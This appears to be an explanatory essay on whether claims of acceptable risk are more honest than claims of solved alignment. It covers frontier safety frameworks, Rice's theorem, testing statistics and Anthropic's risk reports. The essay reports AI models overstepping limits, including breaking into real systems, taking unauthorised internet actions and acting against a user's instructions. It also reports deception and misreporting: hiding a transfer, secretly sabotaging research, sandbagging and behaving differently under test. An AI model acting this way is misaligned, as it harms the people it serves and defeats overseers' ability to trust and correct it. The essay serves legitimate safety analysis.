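# Acceptable Risk or Solved Alignment: Which Safety Claim About an AI Model Is More Honest?

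## What it means to call a model aligned, and to call its risk acceptable

In AI safety, alignment is the property of an AI model whose behaviour, and the reasoning behind it, fit what its developers and users legitimately intend. The companies that build the most capable models rarely assert that a model has this property. They publish estimates of the harm it might do. Two sentences about Claude Opus 4, a model that the American company Anthropic built, show the difference:

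- Claude Opus 4 is aligned.
- There is a very low, but not negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 takes misaligned actions on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

The sentence about risk closely follows *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The sentence about alignment was invented for comparison.

A solution claim is a statement that a model is aligned, or that some method reliably makes models aligned. It is true only if the model's behaviour matches what was intended wherever people use it, including in situations no tester thought of. A single harmful goal that surfaces under rare conditions makes it false. A risk claim is a statement that the chance and size of harm from a model are at some level, given its safeguards and the evidence so far. It covers less ground (here, only actions that feed into a catastrophe) and depends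 on more than the model. The risk claim about Opus 4 could be true even if the model had serious faults, provided that it lacked the skill to do much damage or that Anthropic's monitoring would have caught it. Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and also that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think those two points were enough, so they also went through the most likely routes to harm one by one.

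Anthropic's statements from the summer of 2026 show how calling a model aligned differs from calling its risk acceptable. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes partly to two "alignment issues": motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anyone who had called those models aligned would have been wrong. That same month, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations as "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had previously rated it "very low" and said it raised the rating because of the incidents. The new rating may have been wrong, but the two alignment issues alone do not show that it was.

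A claim about risk can still depend on whether the model is aligned. One of the eight numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Alignment is one of several uncertain inputs to the risk estimate, so poor evidence about it makes the whole estimate less reliable unless other safeguards compensate.

Risk claims are also hard to prove wrong. If a developer puts the chance of some harm at one in a hundred and the harm then happens, the estimate may still have been correct. An observer can ask whether it was reasonable given the evidence at the time, or can collect many such estimates and check their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the harms occurred. There is almost no record of catastrophes to check against, so judging an estimate of catastrophic risk depends almost entirely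 on the developer's evidence and reasoning.

### Company safety frameworks

Today's risk claims grew out of the safety frameworks that AI companies began to publish in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such frameworks earlier that year. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models "at an acceptable level". Sixteen companies agreed to write a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs.

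Most of these frameworks rest on if-then rules. A developer picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. If testing shows that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must put the safeguards in place before release and, at the highest levels, while it is still developing the model. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which include better security against theft of the model and classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones). Anthropic turned these protections on in May 2025. By METR's count, nine of the twelve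 frameworks contain capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

Published assessments are the newest part of the practice. Anthropic published an account of its safeguards in May 2025 and a pilot report on sabotage that October. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally, and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes assessments of individual models, such as the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds.

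Anthropic's older policy dealt with misaligned models directly. For models past a threshold that none had yet reached, the company promised an "affirmative case" that it had found the most relevant risks from misaligned goals and reduced them "to acceptable levels". Even then, it did not promise to show that the model was aligned.

### What "acceptable" adds

Calling a risk acceptable means making a decision about it, beyond estimating that it is low. Engineers in other fields usually set an acceptance criterion in advance, a limit above which they will not take a risk. They compare it with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they have counted all the safeguards. A safety case documents this comparison in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer that writes one commits to the conclusion that the system meets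 the standard.

A risk report states the current level of risk and need not show that this level meets any set standard. Bowman and colleagues chose the term "risk report" to make clear that they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, without arguing that Anthropic had reached a level fixed beforehand. A reader therefore learns how large the company thinks the danger is, but has to look elsewhere for reasons why taking that risk is justified.

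"Low" can also refer to either absolute risk, which is all the harm that might come from a model, or marginal risk, which is what the developer adds to the risk that other developers already cause. If several companies sell models that can explain how to culture a pathogen, one more such model may add little risk, though each of them is dangerous. Whether a risk counts as low can therefore depend on the baseline. In the framework text that METR collected, OpenAI compares the help a model gives would-be makers of biological and chemical weapons with the help available from the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot discount the help that a rival's chatbot would have given anyway.

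### Three tests of honesty

A safety claim can be flawed in several ways even when nobody is lying, so it helps to ask three separate questions about it.

The test of truth is simple to state for a claim that alignment is solved, though perhaps nobody can apply it. For a claim that risk is acceptable, the test is hard to separate from the question of evidence, because there is no record of outcomes to check the claim against.

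A safety claim is calibrated when the speaker's confidence matches the evidence. Claiming more safety, or more certainty about it, than the evidence supports is overclaiming. A developer that calls its model aligned because its tests found no problems is overclaiming, even if it happens to be right. Exaggerating the danger is also miscalibrated. Anthropic (2026), announcing its rewritten policy, described evidence that didn't settle whether the risk was low or high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the matter ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. A company in that position is calibrated only if it admits that it does not know how high the risk is.

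A statement passes the test of the whole picture if it leaves the reader with a true impression, omissions included. It can fail even when every word is accurate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, concedes such a case in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but many readers took it as a binding promise to stop alone if necessary. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is a good example of passing the test. The reviewers, from METR, say at the start that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, that their review is "relatively lightweight", and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

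Risk claims are most likely to fail this test when readers mistake their scope. The pilot report on Opus 4 dealt with sabotage. A reader who took "very low risk" to cover everything that might go wrong with the model, from bad medical advice to fraud, would be misled, and a summary that left out the word "sabotage" would contribute to the mistake.

### The argument

The case for preferring risk claims can then take the form of three premises and a conclusion.

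1. No developer can prove a model aligned.
2. A claim that is probabilistic, counts several layers of safeguards and stays open to revision can be true.
3. Demanding a solution from developers invites them to overclaim.
4. Therefore risk claims are the more honest kind of claim.

The first premise implies that anyone who calls a model aligned today does so without sufficient grounds. It does not make any solution claim false, since a model might be aligned even if nobody could demonstrate it. One obstacle to better grounds is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The premise is also limited to the present. Karnofsky sees a real chance that researchers will come to understand the risks of misalignment very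 well, perhaps with the help of AI, and an equally real chance that they will be left with "an educated guess".

The conclusion compares kinds of claim, so a particular risk claim can still be dishonest. The second premise is only that such a claim *can* be true. Whether a developer's claim is honest depends on how the developer arrived at the estimate and what it left out.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It combines statements from people who each hold part of it, most of whom work for the companies whose claims are at issue. Anthropic and Karnofsky are the most explicit. Karnofsky is also an interested party, as the main designer of the current policy and a co-author of the pilot report on sabotage, though he writes that the views in his essay are his own.

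OpenAI comes closest to stating the first two premises together. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it writes that probably "no single intervention is the 'solution'" for safe AI. It proposes layering safeguards, as in aviation and nuclear power, each with its own strengths and gaps, so that all of them would have to fail before harm occurs. It treats its methods as provisional, and its framework provides for revising them. It believes that more intelligent models can help to align superintelligent ones, but adds that this is "not yet proven". Anthropic has warned investors that it may not fully understand how its own models work, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Neither company quite claims that proof is impossible, and OpenAI does not draw the conclusion about honesty.

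The third premise comes mainly from Karnofsky. Under the old policy, he writes, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, a great sacrifice with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He expects honesty to be easier in Risk Reports because their findings trigger no drastic penalty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, relays the same argument that burdensome requirements gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare its thresholds crossed, which could mislead others about the risk.

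Karnofsky's testimony supports the broad idea that heavy penalties for bad news distort what a company reports. But the pressure he describes was on judgements about thresholds and safeguards, which were claims about risk, and no one had asked Anthropic to declare a model aligned. A demand for solved alignment would plausibly have the same effect, but that is an inference. When money or permission depends on the answer, the same pressure could distort a claim of acceptable risk as easily as a claim of solved alignment.

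A company can also be honest about a risk without doing enough to reduce it. It could announce, correctly and with all the relevant detail, that its model is likely to cause a disaster, and then release it. METR's original 2023 proposal, as Karnofsky quotes it, allowed something close to this. A developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous might in some scenarios keep building more powerful systems itself, so long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Such a developer could pass all three tests of honesty while imposing a grave risk on everyone else. Karnofsky does not claim otherwise, and he agrees with the message that regulators might take from the new policy, "We can't leave this up to the companies."

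Others object to the risk-taking itself. The day before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported the statement in the Center's own newsletter, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, under a heading that contrasted the sale with Anthropic's warnings of existential threats.

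## Why no developer can prove that a model is aligned

Whether the argument's first premise holds depends on what counts as a proof. A mathematical proof needs an exact definition of alignment and a way to check that a model satisfies it. An empirical case needs tests that the model passes, plus a reason to expect the same behaviour everywhere else. Developers of today's models have none of these. Better engineering may close some of the gaps. One gap results from a theorem, though the theorem covers less than people often assume.

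### Nobody has an exact statement to prove

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives one possible exact definition of alignment. It uses a judge function, a program that takes a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output was acceptable and "false" if it was not. By this definition, a model is aligned if the judge returns "true" for every possible input. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge exists so that they can proceed with the mathematics, but they say that writing it is the main difficulty in practice.

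Developers have so far described how their models should behave in prose. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI a Model Spec, while Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments show how hard it would be to turn such prose into a program. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the assistant on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. He asked it to clean up a spreadsheet, and called an entry recording a $35,000 transfer to himself outdated. The model removed the entry. In another run, the model worked out that he was hiding money from his investors. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop acting.

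Lynch and colleagues treat both runs as failures. A judge function would have to reject the edit, though changing a line in a spreadsheet is nearly always harmless. It would also have to reject the warning, though the warning was accurate and protected the people being cheated. Many thoughtful people would disagree about the warning, but the function would need a settled answer to that case and every other case a model might meet.

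A formal target that is easier to write down may be the wrong target. Melo and colleagues give the example of a game-playing program whose designers want it to finish the game but reward it for its score. The program may find a trick that earns points indefinitely. Someone could correctly prove that it maximises its score, but the proof would not show that it does what its designers want. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to write formal safety specifications, but they concede in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though theorists have made proposals for both.

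A judge of outputs also does not assess the reasoning behind a model's behaviour, which is part of alignment as defined at the start. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves would satisfy a judge that sees only inputs and outputs, for as long as that expectation lasted.

### Rice's theorem

Even if somebody wrote the judge, a developer would still want a checker, a program that could read the code of any AI system and report whether the system always satisfies the judge. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can correctly report, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the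 code itself, such as its length.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. It starts with a hypothetical perfect checker that can tell whether a program ever produces some forbidden output, along with any program A and any input to A.

1. Write a new program B that first runs A on that input, silently, and then produces the forbidden output.
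2. If A stops, B goes on to misbehave. If A runs forever, B never reaches the point of misbehaving.
3. Give the code of B to the checker. The verdict on B reveals whether A stops.

The perfect checker would therefore answer a question that Turing proved no algorithm can answer, so it cannot exist. Melo and colleagues also describe the problem as a contest in which an adversary builds a model that runs a copy of the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicted.

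The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, which programmers do write, or a cautious checker that never approves an unsafe program but sometimes returns "don't know". Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary" for this reason. They argue that developers should build systems out of parts with proven properties, instead of training a system first and trying to establish its alignment afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge examines each output as the model produces it, and the system returns a harmless default if the judge rejects the output. Such a system satisfies the judge by construction, whatever network is inside it, so its alignment depends on having the right judge.

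Today's language models are easier to check than arbitrary programs in one respect. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of computation for each step and then stops, so Turing's halting problem does not arise for a single step. In principle, a developer could run the judge on every possible input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a message of a thousand characters, at eight bits each, allows about 10^2408 different inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a practical limit of around 2^80, or about 10^24. Alignment with a given judge is therefore decidable for a single step, but deciding it would take far too much computation. When a developer runs the model in a loop, as an agent that keeps acting until it considers its task finished, the computation is no longer guaranteed to stop unless the developer limits the number of steps.

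In a more recent single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that modify themselves. He grants that one fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment, though the computation is intractable in the worst case. He then applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He also argues that a more capable AI supervisor would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be a general system that needs auditing.

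Gumbau Mezquita concludes that safety can be certified to last only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour and so is no longer general. That conclusion is stronger than Rice's theorem supports. A designer could build a system that accepts a change to itself only when the change comes with a proof that it preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges such schemes but says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. They may, but whether the sacrifice is tolerable is an engineering question that the theorem does not settle.

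Some researchers doubt that Rice's theorem applies to alignment at all. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether a machine will harm people or can be contained. Fox uses a different formalism for the traits people want in machines, such as being moral or contained, and finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a given trait is decidable. This is a modest result, because deciding these traits is not necessarily impossible but may still be infeasible in practice.

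Rice's theorem therefore gives the first premise less support than it seems to. A developer who says a theorem rules out proving any model aligned is also overclaiming. The better reason is that developers produce today's models by training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Nobody designed the resulting network to be checkable, so most of the evidence about it has to come from testing.

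### How much clean tests can show

Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no failures. Let p be the chance that the model fails on a single use, and suppose the tests are independent random samples of real use. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians conventionally ask which p would make the clean run a 5% coincidence:

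(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

A hundred thousand clean tests sound like a great many. The upper bound they give is 3 in 100,000, and if people use the model ten million times a day, that rate means 300 failures a day. The bound falls only in proportion to the amount of testing:

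| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failures per use | Failures this allows at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 100 days |

The 300 failures are an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more frequent than they are. The limit also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long.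 An AI model that plants a subtle flaw in a long piece of code might pass a test because nobody found the flaw.

Engineers met this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. The usual target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a one-half chance of surviving another period of the same length. Such an observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing, about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that it will run for another billion.

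Butler and Finelli reached similar figures at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. An estimate based on one failure would still have a large statistical error, so a proper test would take longer.

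AI developers have an advantage over the makers of flight computers because copies of a model are cheap to run. By the same arithmetic, a million copies would cut the testing time to about fourteen months. But each copy would need its own stream of varied and realistic work, and someone would have to judge every result. Butler and Finelli note that checking whether each answer is correct adds to the testing time.

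Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem either. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so the ones that remain are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A harmful disposition that a model shows only under unusual conditions would be a fault of this kind.

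All these calculations also depend on the tests resembling real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knows how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a human stepping in. That record stops being a good guide if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars. They also note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Those users were looking for failures, and a random sample of ordinary requests gives little idea of what such people will find.

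### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that tests sample a model's ordinary behavior. A language model might behave differently because it is being tested, and then the tests are only a sample of how it behaves when tested. Flight software does not have this problem, because an aircraft's computer does not behave differently on a test bench.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Of 100,000 clean tests, only 10,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound from the rule of three then rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 10,000, or from 300 failures a day to 3,000. If the model instead misbehaves only when it is confident that the situation is real, and no test ever makes it confident, then none of the 100,000 tests is informative and the rule gives no upper bound.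 A developer can't correct the bound without knowing how often the model recognises tests and what it does when it recognises one.

Researchers have begun to measure how well models recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models which kind each one was. They put the question in several wordings and used the set that worked best for each model. They scored the models by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families, Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for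 Claude Opus 4.6.

Li and colleagues built on a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 where the model was acting as an agent. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable, because the transcripts and questions changed. Li and colleagues also found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change which model ranked first.

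These figures show how well models can recognise an evaluation when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound, assuming that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The lower bound comes from cases in which a model raises the suspicion itself. In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that year that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

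In simulations that Lynch and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026, some models remarked far more often than others that they might be in an evaluation. In a scenario about sabotaging an AI laboratory's research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20, and models from other companies in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only model that repeatedly sabotaged the work in secret, in 11 of the 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it had voiced the suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it had not, so the remarks do not explain the sabotage, though the numbers are small. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model's silence is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

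Li and colleagues cite better evidence that awareness matters. In several experiments, including some of Anthropic's, researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with a model's awareness of being tested, and its behaviour on safety tests changed. Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. A developer may therefore overestimate the danger after seeing bad behaviour in a simulation, or underestimate it after seeing good behaviour.

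### Whether engineers could build a guarantee

Some researchers accept nearly everything said here about testing and draw the opposite moral. If tests cannot give strong assurance, they argue, developers should build systems that come with a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call this guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them
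- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

For an AI that proposes settings for a chemical plant, the world model would describe how temperature and pressure respond to each setting. The specification might require the chance of exceeding a certain pressure to stay below one in a million a year. The verifier would approve a setting only with a certificate that it meets this limit.

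Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this design, because the verifier checks one system, or one proposed action, and can reject whatever it fails to certify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people can require an AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, even if they don't understand its neural network. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so a simple program could check proofs from a very capable and untrustworthy AI. A certificate that covers every input the world model allows would also hold whether or not the AI thought it was being tested. Tegmark and Omohundro expect progress in automated theorem proving to make such proofs increasingly routine.

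Dalrymple and colleagues support the programme with examples from other fields of engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade. Society demands quantitative assurance for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they see no reason to ask less of AI systems that could do as much damage. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to have very high confidence beforehand that the world will be safe, rather than merely to find out later that it was, and they think provable safety is the only way to get that confidence.

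The usual objection to a proof of alignment is that it applies to a formal description of the model and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini had already made this point about conventional software. An engineer can allow for such uncertainty by making a bridge stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no clear equivalent. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He suggests that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised", and that a design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing power.

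The remark about physics is the weaker half of his objection, since bridges designed with classical physics remained sound after the discovery of quantum mechanics. Predicting people is the more serious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. For a pressure vessel, that is a large but familiar task. For an assistant that talks to millions of people about their health, money and politics, the world model would have to predict what readers do with what they read. They propose to deal with gaps by using many world models at once, by leaning towards caution where the model is rough and, where a proof is out of reach, by accepting an estimated upper bound on the chance of harm. The more a guarantee depends on such estimates, the closer it comes to the kind of judgement it was meant to replace.

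Since 2024 the programme has not changed how developers of the most capable models argue that those models are safe. The position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues outlined approaches and open problems but did not present a guaranteed system. Two years later, Li and colleagues still described evaluations as the primary evidence behind safety cases across the industry. Gumbau Mezquita's theoretical work has mostly clarified what guarantees would require. Guarantees look much more plausible for narrow systems in well-understood settings, like the chemical plant, than for a general-purpose chatbot, though this engineering judgement could be wrong.

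Even if efforts to build guaranteed safe AI succeeded, they would support a claim of acceptable risk, not solved alignment. A guaranteed safe system would come with a bound on the probability of specified harms under stated assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable level beforehand. They disagree with companies that describe risk in words like "low" about how much evidence a risk claim needs, and they ask for much more.

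### How low a risk anyone can show

The obstacles to proving that a model is aligned also make it hard to show that its risk is very low. Without an exact definition of harm, a developer cannot be sure that a risk estimate includes every harm that matters. If the model passes all n tests, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence, at best, that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The bound is weaker if the model may have recognised that some of the tests were tests.

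Multiplying the small failure probabilities of layered safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli gave the example of three teams writing separate versions of a program, where the system fails only if at least two versions err at the same moment. If each version errs once in a million runs and the errors are independent, at least two err together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system's chance of failing is then about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

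The assumption that errors are independent has held up poorly in experiments. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more coinciding errors than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this would happen even if the teams never spoke to one another, because some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. A safeguard in which one AI model monitors another could have the same weakness, especially if the two learned from similar data. Testing cannot show whether errors are independent at the low failure rates that matter, because errors that coincide once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of trials.

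Combining different kinds of evidence helps, but only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini considered a product with a long run of clean tests whose makers also had a good record with similar products. An observer should trust it more than if only one of these were true, but not dramatically more. They also considered an observer who expects a million hours without failure after only a thousand hours of testing. That observer would have to more or less believe the million-hour figure before the testing began.

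Developers of AI models are in much the same position when they call the risk of a catastrophe very low. They may have good arguments, for example that their models lack strong covert abilities, and they may be right. But a hundred thousand tests without a failure, even if the tests are perfect, cannot distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. When the stated risk is far below what the tests could detect, most of the confidence in it comes from the developer's judgement.

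## How a layered and revisable risk claim is built

When a stated risk is too low for any test to confirm, the estimate has to be supported by reasoning. The fullest published example is the misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. It puts the argument's second premise into practice by supporting a claim that is probabilistic, takes several layers of safeguards into account and is open to revision.

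The whole report is 186 pages long and also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. It describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. The misalignment part focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall and has no plans to release it.

### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic is concerned that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might, on its own initiative, use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. The concern does not include criminals' use of a model.

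Most of the harm would be indirect. Anthropic's February 2026 report focused on acts that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 2%, such an act would raise it to at least 3%. According to the report, a model might act this way because it pursues dangerous goals persistently, pursues them only in some situations, or makes innocent mistakes where the stakes are high.

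In August, Anthropic used the word "misaligned" to describe a model's computations rather than the model as a whole. A model can therefore do nearly all its work as intended and still add to the risk through the rest. Under this definition, evaluators can estimate the harm a model might do without first deciding whether the model is aligned.

Anthropic lists eight routes to such harm. Broadly, a model could weaken safety research, help later misaligned models, escape the company's monitoring, or interfere inside other AI developers and governments. The February report listed the same eight.

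### How the estimate breaks down

Anthropic defines the risk as an expected harm, which is the average harm over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. It counts only the catastrophic harm that the safeguards fail to stop. The total has three parts:

total risk = harm through the eight listed routes + harm through routes that nobody listed + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

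Most of the analysis deals with the eight listed routes. Anthropic divides the harm that might come through them according to the kind of misalignment behind it:

- Known misalignment is bad behaviour that researchers have already seen.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment is a severe fault that nobody has detected, although it affects the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment is a severe fault that nobody has detected and that appears only in particular situations.

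For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × share of that harm that the safeguards miss

Six of the report's eight numbered claims concern these products. Five appear in the table, and the sixth, Claim 1, is an assumption behind the others.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if nothing stopped it | Share the safeguards miss |
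|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim that it would be low | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

This breakdown lets a reader see which factors each risk estimate depends on. Known misalignment certainly exists, so its estimate depends on limited harm and effective safeguards. The estimate for unknown pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely, because Anthropic does not claim that the harm would be small and is only moderately confident that its safeguards would prevent it.

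Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose known misalignment is certain to exist, would do 1 unit of harm, and gets past the safeguards 20% of the time. Its expected harm is 0.2 units. Context-dependent misalignment has a 2% chance of existing, would do 50 units of harm, and also gets past the safeguards 20% of the time, which adds 0.2. Pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% chance of existing, would do 1,000 units of harm, and gets past the safeguards 40% of the time, which adds 0.4. The total is 0.8 units. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were 1% instead, the total would be 4.4 units, more than five times as high.

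### The evidence for each claim

Claim 2 is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Anthropic had seen its models behave in worrying ways, but it attributed this to the models trying too hard to complete their tasks and found no sign that they were hiding other aims. It cautioned that sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) is inherently hard to detect. It also cautioned that it had not yet reviewed the records of an incident it later described, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic therefore rated the harm from known misalignment before that category was complete.

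Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

1. Earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways, did not turn out to have such a fault.
2. Researchers have deliberately trained models to be misaligned, but the resulting behaviour was easy to notice, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce anything so extreme.
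3. The models would probably have shown such a fault during training, and they did not.
4. An alignment assessment, which Anthropic had tested for its ability to find faults, did not find one.

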